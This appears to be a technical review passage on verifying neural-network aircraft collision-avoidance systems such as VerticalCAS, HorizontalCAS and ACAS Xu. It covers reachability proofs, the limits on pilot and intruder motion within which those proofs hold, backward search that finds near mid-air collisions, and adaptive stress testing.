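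The winning strategy for vertical manoeuvres is to add the intruder's greatest possible acceleration to the acceleration the advisory already requires. If the advisory requires a quarter of g and the intruder can accelerate at up to an eighth, the ownship must accelerate at three-eighths of g, or about 12.1 ft/s². The original safe region then still applies, because the ownship's acceleration relative to the intruder is at least as great as before, however the intruder manoeuvres. An ownship that cannot accelerate that hard does not have this guarantee. A separate version instead lets the intruder vary its horizontal closing speed, but not turn back and chase the ownship.

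Jeannin and colleagues proved that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. Cleaveland and colleagues' guarantee is weaker in this respect, because they proved only that the pilot has a response that avoids one. A pilot who complies with the advisory but accelerates less than the strategy requires may still have an NMAC.

### Carrying the proofs over to networks

The theorem about safe regions holds whatever kind of system chooses the advisories. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* to prove networks safe for unlimited time. A verifier shows that, in every state the theorem covers, the network gives only advisories the theorem allows. The theorem's guarantee then applies to the network, without any need to calculate reachable sets. The main obstacle is that the regions have curved boundaries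 and complicated conditions, while most verifiers accept only simple linear conditions. For VerticalCAS, a straightforward translation could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries, which Teuber and colleagues reduced to about 19,000.

They checked eight of the earlier VerticalCAS networks against intruders in level flight. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories passed. The other six failed, and the method mapped all of their unsafe regions, which ranged from 5,259 in one network to 49,428 in another. In one example, the network reversed a climb advisory to a strong descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed gave some unsafe advisories.

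These failures do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which concerned different, smaller networks and used a different test. Teuber and colleagues use the stricter safe regions, so they reject an advisory that would be unsafe to keep following even if the network would correct it a second later. But their test is more lenient when the network gives no alert, because it ignores "clear of conflict". Most of the bad advisories that Julian and colleagues found in the same family of networks were "clear of conflict", so a network could pass Teuber and colleagues' test and still have the most common fault.

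Any proof about the table would also hold for a system that always gave the same advisories. Christensen and colleagues build such systems for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS by storing a list of the network's mistakes alongside it. The system checks the list for the current state first and uses the network only if the state is not there. Their best networks reproduce at least 97% of the table, so the list is short enough to make the whole system smaller than the table by a factor of nearly 1,000 for HorizontalCAS and more than 10 for VerticalCAS.

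The match is exact only at the grid points. An earlier system for ACAS Xu guaranteed the match over whole boxes of states, but only for τ = 0 and one pair of speeds.

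## Finding how much the aircraft's motion must be constrained for the proof to hold

The baseline proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS assume that pilots respond at once and almost exactly as advised, and that the intruder flies straight and level. A proof is useful in practice only if it still holds when aircraft deviate somewhat from these assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer measured how much deviation their proofs allowed by widening the limits on acceleration or turn rate by δ and rerunning the analysis, increasing δ until an NMAC cell appeared on a list.

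### Why the MDP's own limits are too wide

A reachability list records only whether an encounter can enter a cell, not how likely it is to do so. If the aircraft's motion is constrained by the limits of the MDP that produced the table, which are the natural choice, the list treats ten straight seconds of upward acceleration by the intruder the same as level flight, even though the acceleration has a probability of only 0.25¹⁰ (about one in a million). After those ten seconds, an intruder that began in level flight is climbing at 2,400 ft/min, and the strongest advisory requires the ownship to climb at only 2,500 ft/min. If the intruder keeps accelerating, it will outclimb an ownship that climbs at only the required rate.

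Discarding improbable sequences would not solve the problem, because every individual sequence is improbable. In the most likely ten-second sequence in the MDP, both aircraft draw their middle acceleration every time. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 each second, which again comes to 0.25¹⁰ over ten seconds, or about one in a million. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the sequences that end in an NMAC, which reachability analysis does not calculate.

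More realistic pilot models make a worst-case proof even harder. In the model used by Katz and colleagues (2021), a pilot who receives an advisory accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. A worst-case proof would have to cover a pilot who does so whenever it is dangerous, and no policy can protect that pilot.

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) show the effect on a simpler problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They disturbed the engine by up to a fixed fraction of its full power. Random disturbances did not change the longest time the car took in simulation, because they averaged out. When the disturbance always opposed the engine, the simulated car still reached the top for any fraction below 0.5, but the proof held only up to 0.25. The remaining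 gap comes at least partly from the rounding up of cells, so a breaking point found by this method may understate how much disturbance the system can tolerate.

### Wider limits on vertical motion

In VerticalCAS, δ widens the ownship's acceleration limits at both ends, for every advisory at once.

| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical gap at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest gap once the lists settle (ft) | Proof |
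|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | succeeds |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | succeeds |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | succeeds |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | succeeds |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | succeeds |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | succeeds |
| 6 | 12 | none | fails |

The breaking point lies somewhere between 5 and 6 ft/s², or about a sixth of g. The gap shrinks unevenly, by 160 ft between δ = 1 and δ = 2 but by only 15 ft in the next step, probably because some new sequence of advisories becomes possible at δ = 2. Extrapolating from the first two rows would have given a far too optimistic breaking point.

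Another weakness of the result at δ = 5 is that it does not rule out an NMAC between the once-a-second checks. The gap exceeds the NMAC threshold by only 1 ft, and an ownship accelerating at 17 ft/s² can come about 2 ft closer between two checks than it is at either of them. The 13 ft margin at δ = 4 is large enough to rule out an NMAC between checks.

The next table compares these limits with the MDP's. For advisories other than COC, it gives the size of the acceleration in the advised direction.

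| | MDP (ft/s²) | Proof, δ = 0 | Proof, δ = 5 | δ needed to cover the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 to 3 | −8 to 8 | 7.7 |
| DNC, DND, DES1500, CL1500 | 8.33 to 16.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 4.0 |
| Strengthened advisories | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 to 18.4 | 2.8 |
| Intruder | −4 to 4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

From δ = 4 onwards, the proof covers everything the MDP allows the ownship to do during an alert, but covering the MDP's range when there is no alert (COC) would take a δ well above the value at which the proof fails. Increasing δ does not widen the intruder's limits. Because only the relative motion matters, letting the intruder accelerate at up to 4 ft/s² would have much the same effect as adding 4 to δ. By that rough estimate, the MDP's full limits correspond to a δ of about 8 during alerts and nearly 12 under COC. The estimate is if anything too low, because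 the ownship stops accelerating once it reaches the ordered rate, while the intruder can keep accelerating. The proof also covers vertical rates only up to 2,500 ft/min, whereas the MDP allows up to 6,000.

Because δ changes every limit together, the experiment does not show which one breaks the proof. Some arithmetic suggests that the limit under COC matters a great deal. Suppose a level ownship is ordered to descend at 1,500 ft/min. Compared with an aircraft that reached that rate instantly, it loses 26 ft if it accelerates at 12.2 ft/s² and 43 ft if it accelerates at 7.2 ft/s², a difference of less than 20 ft. If the ownship is climbing at 2,500 ft/min when the order comes, the losses are 182 ft and 309 ft, a difference of 127 ft. A wide limit under COC makes such a climb easier to reach. From level flight, an unalerted pilot needs about 14 seconds to build up a 2,500 ft/min climb at 3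 ft/s², but only 5 seconds at 8 ft/s².

The breaking point is also specific to one set of networks and cells, so anyone who retrains the networks or changes the grid has to measure it again. In their earlier study, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a different set of VerticalCAS networks safe for pilots who respond with between a quarter and a third of g, but the proof failed when they let pilots use up to half of g. The proof holds for the later networks at δ = 5, where the limit for every alert is above half of g.

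### Wider limits on turns

HorizontalCAS tolerates much less. With its original networks, the proof holds at δ = 0, where the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, over 500 ft more than needed to avoid an NMAC. But a slight increase in δ makes an NMAC reachable, so a large margin at δ = 0 is not evidence of robustness.

Small turn rates matter so much because the sideways displacement they cause grows with the square of time. An intruder turning at 0.2°/s would need half an hour to fly a full circle, but at 185 ft/s it would be about 520 ft to the side of its original path after 40 seconds. That is more than the radius of the NMAC zone, and HorizontalCAS encounters can last 80 seconds or more.

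Julian and Kochenderfer repaired the system by lowering the penalty for alerting, recomputing the table and retraining the networks. The new policy alerts in a larger region, so the ownship turns away sooner, and the proof holds at δ = 0.2.

| | MDP (°/s) | Proof, original networks | Proof, retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Weak turn | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
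| Strong turn | 2 to 4 | 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Intruder | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Even after retraining, the proof covers none of the MDP's ranges. Its limits for a strong turn exclude the MDP's average of 3°/s, so a pilot who turned at exactly that rate would be outside the guarantee. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the retrained networks alert more often, but not how much more often. A designer would need that figure to decide whether gaining 0.2°/s is worth the extra alerts.

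### The same test on a small-drone prototype

In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to the turn advisories of an early ACAS sXu prototype, which is closer to a real system than HorizontalCAS (*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*). They compressed a table of 121 million states into 50 networks, which choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states. For the proof, they fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s.

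At δ = 0, the analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells. When the number of cells was increased to 34.6 million, with no change to the aircraft or the networks, the analysis proved that the aircraft stay 1,000 ft apart.

Irfan and colleagues then widened the turn limits and ran the same analysis on the original table for comparison. They also tried easier starting states, in which the intruder is already at the ownship's altitude when it comes into range, so it cannot appear close by from above or below. The results table gives the separation in feet that the analysis could guarantee, which must be at least 500 for the proof to hold.

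| δ (°/s) | Networks, all starts | Table, all starts | Networks, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | not given | not given | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | not given | not given | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | not given | not given | 820 | 460 |

Unlike the original HorizontalCAS networks, these networks can be proven safe at δ = 0.1 without retraining. The speeds probably help, since the ownship is 44 ft/s faster than the intruder here and only 15 ft/s faster in HorizontalCAS, but the two studies also use different networks and cells. Limiting the starting states helps much more, and for encounters that begin at the same altitude, the proof still holds at δ = 0.5, the largest value tested. That is also the first value at which the limits for a strong turn include 3°/s,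 the turn rate the advisory represents.

Irfan and colleagues take the comparison with the table as a sign that compression does not make the system less safe. The comparison shows that the networks could be proved safe wherever the table could. But the figures are only lower limits on separation, so they do not show that the networks keep aircraft farther apart than the table does. The method may give looser limits for the table.

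The study also shows that a network's local accuracy is a weak predictor of its behavior over whole encounters. Irfan and colleagues checked whether the networks gave the same advisory throughout sampled regions where the table gives only one. In the worst of 45 networks, this held for only 67% of the sampled volume, yet the proof for whole encounters at δ = 0 still succeeded.

### Slow pilots and uncertain positions

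All the results so far assume that the pilot reacts immediately. To include a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds. The program then has to store, for each cell, every sequence of three advisories that could have led there. With nine possible advisories, there can be up to 729 sequences per cell.

With this delay, the VerticalCAS proof fails even at δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship. The system orders a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory and climbs through the intruder's altitude. The ownship is now above the intruder, so the system orders a climb. By then the pilot has started following the earlier order to descend, and flies back towards the intruder. Because the pilot is always one advisory behind, this cycle can continue until the aircraft meet.

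Julian and Kochenderfer broke the cycle with an online cost. They counted the reversals in each encounter and made the system keep its previous advisory whenever the network would have reversed a second time. With that rule, the proof succeeds for a three-second delay. The repair needs no retraining because it doesn't change the networks.

The rule has a drawback that this proof could not reveal, because the intruder in the proof never manoeuvres. When an intruder manoeuvres late, a second reversal is sometimes the right response. A designer who adopts the rule because of the proof should also test it in simulation against intruders that manoeuvre.

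Errors in the measured position cause a similar failure in HorizontalCAS. When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged the cells to allow for errors of 5% of the range (500 ft for an intruder 10,000 ft away), the system could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn in many cells, whatever the previous advisory. The analysis therefore had to allow for the system switching between left and right until the aircraft meet. They suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or using the same online cost as before, but they do not report a proof with either.

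### An intruder as capable as the ownship

No proof can hold against an intruder that matches the ownship's control authority (its speed, turn rate and acceleration), because it can chase the ownship. In practice the proof fails before that point. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both HorizontalCAS aircraft the same speed, they could not prove safety, which they attribute to rounding in the analysis. In the toy example, an intruder that follows the ownship move for move stays one level away, and the proof succeeds because the levels are exact. If each list were rounded outwards by even a tenth of a level per second, the gap would appear to shrink and would vanish after ten seconds. For the proof to hold, the ownship therefore needs enough extra control authority to offset the rounding as well as escape the intruder.

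For vertical manoeuvres, the strategy that Cleaveland and colleagues proved safe provides that advantage directly, because the ownship adds the intruder's maximum acceleration to its own. Another possibility is to infer during the flight whether the intruder is complying with ACAS. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) sets up an encounter in which the intruder may or may not comply and can accelerate vertically at up to 3 m/s² (9.8 ft/s²). The system can infer compliance from radio calls and from the intruder's path, which would allow tighter limits for an intruder that appears to comply. However, each kind of evidence wrongly identifies an intruder as compliant once in 10,000 times, so any guarantee that relies on the tighter limits is partly probabilistic.

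### How pilots respond in practice

The assumed limits can be compared with records of what pilots do. In the standard pilot model, which TCAS also uses, the pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates at 0.25 g, or about 8 ft/s². For later advisories in the same encounter, the delay is 2.5 seconds and the acceleration is 0.35 g.

An acceleration of a quarter of g is within the VerticalCAS limits at δ = 5. Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier study proved safety for that acceleration combined with a three-second delay, once it barred repeated reversals. Neither study reports a proof for the full five-second delay, so neither guarantee covers even the pilot response that the standards assume.

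Real pilots are slower and more varied. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 first advisories in a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. At most 33% of pilots complied correctly with orders to climb or descend, under either of two assessment methods and at every time measured after the advisory. With the method that allows for reaction time, about 40% of pilots moved in the right direction but too weakly, and about 5% moved the wrong way. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the reversals and strengthenings, the advisories that a late rescue depends on.

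Compliance was higher in American data, but the test was much easier. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 encounters and counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory asks for 1,500 ft/min. Overall, 56% of pilots complied. Only 29% did when the advisory opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent, which is when a weak response loses the most height, by the arithmetic above. Excluding approaches to parallel runways raises that 29% to 47%.

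Both sets of figures probably understate how well pilots would respond in real danger. Many of the advisories were nuisance alerts, and American crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. Londner and Moss therefore warn against treating every failure to comply as a loss of safety. Radar also measures the response coarsely because it updates only every four or five seconds. Still, the proofs require a faster response than the standard one, and in Europe at most a third of pilots achieved even the standard response when told to climb or descend.

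A worst-case proof cannot cover a pilot who ignores the advisory, however wide its limits, because the ownship is then no safer than an aircraft without the system. Somebody has to count such pilots separately, and airlines are getting better ways to do it. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* checks the response to a single advisory using the more refined of the two European methods, and IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add indicators based on that method to its data service for airlines in 2025. The limits are easier to defend for an unmanned aircraft that carries out its advisories automatically, because an engineer can measure the autopilot's delay and acceleration in advance.

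### A procedure for finding the limits

Taken together, these experiments suggest a way to test a new system.

1. Begin with limits narrow enough for the proof to succeed, and record the smallest separation along with the networks and cells used.
2. Widen one limit at a time and leave the others alone. The list should include the ownship's motion under COC, its motion during alerts, the pilot's delay, the position error, and the intruder's speed and manoeuvres. For each, record the last value that passes and the first that fails.
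3. Compare each breaking point with flight data, and start with the limit that falls furthest short.
4. Look at the sequence of cells that led to the NMAC, and choose a repair that suits it.

| Sign in the failed run | Repair | Where it has worked | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation grows when the cells shrink | Finer cells | ACAS sXu prototype: from inconclusive to 1,000 ft | Computing time |
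| The system alerts too late | Lower alert cost and retraining | HorizontalCAS: δ from 0 to 0.2°/s | More alerts |
| Advisories keep reversing | Online cost against a second reversal | VerticalCAS: three-second delay | Less able to answer a late manoeuvre |
| The intruder can keep up, or appears too close | Narrower operating range | ACAS sXu prototype: δ from 0.1 to at least 0.5°/s | No guarantee outside the range |

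Using finer cells is the best repair to try first, because it doesn't change the system and can show that nothing was wrong with it. Lowering the alert cost affects every encounter, including the great majority that were never dangerous, so an online cost is preferable if either would work. Narrowing the operating range is justified only if something keeps the aircraft inside it, such as a speed limit or a restriction on where it may fly.

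Retraining or adding an online cost produces a new policy, so every earlier breaking point has to be measured again. The final run should set all the limits to their intended values together, because a system that passes when the pilot's response is only weak or only slow may still fail when it is both.

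## Telling a real collision from a failure of the proof

When a reachability analysis finds that an NMAC cell is reachable, the policy may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose, so the designer doesn't yet know which to fix. For the ACAS sXu prototype, the bounds were too loose, and the proof succeeded with smaller cells. If the policy is unsafe, the analysis fails at every cell size, but the designer can't tell from repeated failures when to stop shrinking the cells and start changing the policy.

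Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, so no program can settle every case. According to Teuber and colleagues, closed-loop tools also cannot prove safety for unlimited time in every state where it is achievable, because of approximation errors.

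One starting state is enough to show that a collision is real and not a failure of the proof, if a simulation from that state using the actual networks ends in an NMAC. Forward analysis is poor at finding such a state because its lists may connect a starting cell to an NMAC cell through a chain of overlapping cells, even though no single flight passes through the whole chain.

### Stepping back from the near miss

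Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, search backward from the NMAC to the start of the encounter. To make this practical, they alter the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before the networks receive it. With a 500 ft grid, for example, any east–west distance between 12,000 and 12,500 ft reaches the network as 12,250 ft. The aircraft still move continuously, but each network now gives the same advisory throughout each grid box, so they can find that advisory by running the network once instead of using a verifier.

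The search works as follows:

1. Divide all NMAC states into small pieces. Only relative motion matters, so the intruder can always sit at the origin, flying east. Grid steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5° give 4 squares of position, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. With five possible latest advisories, and aircraft that are either at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically, the total is 1,267,200 pieces.
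2. For each piece, work out where both aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
3. Run the networks on every grid box that this earlier set touches, and keep only the parts where a network would have issued the advisory. Five networks need checking, one for each advisory that might have come before.
4. If the aircraft in a part that remains are more than 60,760 ft apart, they are beyond the system's range, and the search has found a complete encounter. If no part remains, no encounter leads to this piece. Otherwise, go back another second.

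The second step is exact because a constant turn rate makes the motion reversible. Turning for one second rotates the ownship's velocity by a known angle and moves it by an amount that depends only on that velocity, so its earlier position follows from its present one. The forward method enlarges every set to whole cells. The backward method cuts sets along the edges of the boxes and discards what does not belong, so it does not pick up new impossible states at each step. (The initial pieces do include speeds slightly outside the intended ranges, because straight-sided shapes stand in for arcs.)

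In the toy example with an alert cost of 0.05, only level 0 can lead to level 0 a second later. Tracing two steps back from the NMAC therefore leaves one starting level and one sequence of events, in which the intruder follows the ownship twice.

An encounter found this way occurs in the rounded system, but the original networks might have given different advisories. Bak and Tran therefore take a point from the middle of the starting set and simulate it without rounding. If an NMAC follows, the policy is unsafe. If not, they halve one of the grid steps and search again.

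### What the two theorems cover

Bak and Tran's soundness theorem states that if the search finds no starting state for any piece, the rounded system is safe. Their completeness theorem states that, as the grid gets finer, the method eventually either proves a rounded system safe or finds an NMAC in the original system.

Neither outcome proves the original system safe. The original network may advise a turn at 12,010 ft and none at 12,250 ft, and the search checks only 12,250 ft. A manufacturer could make the proof apply by installing the rounding step on the aircraft, though this usually slightly reduces performance. The same step would make the grid-point check used by Christensen and colleagues cover every input their systems receive.

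The completeness theorem is most useful when every starting state in a small ball leads to an NMAC through the same advisories, because the search must then find one of them if the grid is fine enough. For an isolated bad state, the argument relies on the limited precision of computer numbers, which Bak and Tran concede is less practical. A backward path could in theory continue forever without reaching a starting state, but they never saw this happen.

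Both theorems, like Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, check the aircraft's positions only once a second. The gap between checks matters more here, because two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, pass through the NMAC zone in about 0.4 seconds. The method could therefore miss an NMAC between checks, which weakens its proofs of safety but doesn't cast doubt on the NMACs it finds. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks, as other reachability tools do.

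### Near misses under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran applied the method to the 45 benchmark networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype, under conditions as favourable as they could make them. The sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship turns immediately when advised to, at exactly 1.5 or 3°/s, and flies straight under "clear of conflict". The ownship's speed can range from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder's can be up to 1,200 ft/s.

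On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that also ended in an NMAC on the original networks. Bak and Tran call these encounters collisions and published four in full. The last column below shows what would have happened if the ownship had flown straight from the published starting state.

| Encounter | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Separation with the system (ft) | Separation flying straight (ft) |
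|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intruder from the front left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 |
| B: intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,250 |
| C: aircraft converging vertically | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | about 56,000 |
| D: slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 | about 75 |

In encounter B, the intruder comes up from behind on the left. It would have crossed behind the ownship and passed well to its right. But the system orders a right turn when the intruder is 54,540 ft away, keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, and brings it into the intruder's path.

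Bak and Tran single out B as an NMAC that the system causes, but the system also causes the one in C. The aircraft in C start at different altitudes and reach the same altitude after 75 seconds. If the ownship had flown straight, they would have passed each other while still vertically separated and been more than nine nautical miles apart at 75 seconds. The system's long right turn leaves the ownship flying almost parallel to the intruder, so they are still close when they reach the same altitude.

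In case A, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) would have happened anyway, by a narrow margin. The system orders a turn almost as soon as the intruder comes within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range would allow an earlier turn, but the longer range may not be needed. By the same geometry, a steady weak left turn begun at that moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 ft apart, so the network chose the wrong advisory when a safe one was available.

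D points to a fault in how the networks receive the intruder's bearing. The bearing is an angle from −180° to 180°, so when an intruder directly behind drifts slightly to one side, the input jumps from one end of the range to the other. The advisory then switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, and an NMAC follows 16 seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS networks instead receive distances ahead and to the side, which do not jump.

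The 498.5 ft in C is only 1.5 ft inside the threshold, a much smaller margin than in B, so the result may depend on the simulator. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues ran the same 1,000 random starts of each of their ten encounters through two tools. The results almost matched in eight encounters. In an encounter with an overtaking intruder, the tools gave different advisories at one step, and the ownship's sideways position then differed by up to about 1,100 ft.

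The proofs that those ten encounters are safe do not contradict Bak and Tran's results, because each proof fixed the speeds of both aircraft. In the proof for an overtaking intruder, for instance, the ownship flies at 463 ft/s, four times as fast as in B.

### Speeds at which a proof succeeds

Most of the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe in this range with grid steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and refining the grid produced encounter C, with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s. The original system may be safe or unsafe at speeds between 964.1 and 1,000 ft/s.

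The proof covers speeds that few unmanned aircraft can reach, such as 1,000 ft/s (about 590 knots). Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not fix the system, as D shows.

With the speeds fixed at HorizontalCAS's 200 and 185 ft/s, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for Julian and Kochenderfer's forward method on their smaller networks. But the backward search assumed exact turns and a straight-flying intruder, while the forward method can also handle the wider limits of the δ experiments.

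### Why random simulation misses them

Bak and Tran tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the same faults. For each altitude case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range.

| | Same altitude | Converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
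| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation involved, on average, an ownship at 133 ft/s and an intruder at 998 ft/s. The slowest intruder flew at 928 ft/s, compared with 390 ft/s in D, so anyone relying on these 150 million runs might have concluded that the system was safe against slower intruders. When the aircraft converge vertically, a random run must also start with the right time to loss of vertical separation to produce an NMAC, and 150 million runs produced only about seven.

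Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a benchmark with eight tests. The easiest vary one or two features of the encounter, and the hardest varies all the starting positions, speeds and directions. They judged the hardest test to be beyond existing verification tools, at least for networks without added rounding. Other variants make the tests harder by adding position errors of 100 ft, inexact turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16.

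In their simulations at the same altitude, about 8 in a million encounters in the hardest test ended in an NMAC, close to Bak and Tran's rate of 11 in a million. When the intruder turned steadily instead of flying straight, the rate rose to between 410 and 600 in a million. In a test with the ownship's speed fixed at 111 ft/s and the intruder's at 1,019 ft/s, the rate was about 2,300 in a million even when the intruder flew straight. Simple geometry gives a rate of roughly 2,000 to 2,600 in a million for an ownship that never turns, so the system seems to offer little or no protection at those speeds.

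### Searching for the most likely failure

Backward search needs equations for the motion and a policy that takes little compute to run on millions of grid points. A complete collision-avoidance system also has trackers, coordination messages and internal memory. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested ACAS Xa prototypes that the FAA supplied as compiled programs, whose internal state the researchers could not see. These prototypes used tables, not neural networks.

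Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Searching for any failure, however unlikely, would reveal little, because another pilot can nearly always swerve into the ownship at the last moment. Suppose the toy policy with an alert cost of 0.30, which never alerts, starts at h = 0 with two seconds left. Three sequences end in an NMAC. The intruder may stay level twice, with probability 0.25, or drift one way and then back, with probability 0.0625 for each direction. A successful search returns the first sequence, but not the total NMAC probability of 0.375.

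The search is a game against the collision-avoidance system. Each second, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a change in how a pilot flies before receiving an advisory, and adds the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to its score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely sequences score higher. In the toy example, staying level twice scores −1.39 and drifting away and back scores −2.77. The algorithm gets a large bonus if the sequence ends in an NMAC. Otherwise it loses points equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, which guides it towards nearer misses.

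*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the ACAS X simulator, with its sensor, aircraft and pilot models, is too complicated to control piece by piece. The algorithm therefore chooses the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the algorithm can replay them to return to a promising moment and then try a different continuation. Monte Carlo tree search divides the effort between continuations that have scored well and new ones.

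Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, both equipped with ACAS X and flown by pilots who always comply after a fixed delay, and found NMACs in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the search was designed to find NMACs. An encounter may still be unsafe even if the search finds no NMAC in it.

In many NMACs, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb started its climb from below the other. Other NMACs involved very fast turns or climbs, or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the advisory. Most had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged the combinations very unlikely in practice.

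They also found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some exposed a fault in how aircraft coordinate. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed identical vertical instructions and gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the algorithm for making only one of them fail. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best sequences from each.

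| | NMAC with ACAS X only | NMAC with TCAS only |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences, out of 27,000 | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

The second row is the better comparison because sequences from the same encounter may be nearly identical. The same prototype reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS in large simulations, but it failed in some encounters that TCAS handled. Some of these failures happened because it alerted later, which is also one of the ways ACAS X avoids nuisance alerts.

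The method has spread well beyond aircraft. Katz and colleagues mention driving systems and large language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers it for ship collisions.

### Near misses that the system causes

Bak and Tran argue that encounter B shows a danger in judging these systems by how much they reduce the number of NMACs. Suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without any system. One policy prevents 950 of them and causes no new ones. Another prevents 980 but causes 30 new ones. Both have a risk ratio of 0.05, so the ratio does not show that the second policy endangered 30 pairs of aircraft that would otherwise have been safe.

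This criticism of relying on the ratio alone is fair and easy to act on. Simulating each encounter with and without the system separates the NMACs it causes from those it fails to prevent. The side-by-side version of adaptive stress testing could search directly for the NMACs the system causes if the aircraft with TCAS were replaced by one with no collision avoidance system.

The networks are copies of an early prototype that nobody has put into service, so there is good reason not to treat B as a fault in the standardised ACAS Xu, which uses tables and can also give vertical advisories. Bak and Tran did not replay their encounters on the original table, so the fault could lie in the table or in the copying. But using a table does not rule out the problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' encounters, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft/s. ACAS X advises both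 to level off, but they cross in altitude before they can, and a stronger advisory in the same direction brings them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gives no advisory and no NMAC occurs.

Another reply is that such encounters hardly ever happen. This is persuasive for B and C. B pairs an ownship at 68 knots with an intruder at 650 knots, and slow aircraft mostly fly low, where American rules limit most traffic to 250 knots. The intruder in C is supersonic. The reply is much weaker for D, whose speeds of 66 and 231 knots could belong to a small drone and an airliner approaching an airport. In D, the system has over two minutes to act and fails to prevent the NMAC, though it doesn't cause it. Sampling speeds and directions evenly cannot show how often such an encounter occurs, because that depends on real traffic.

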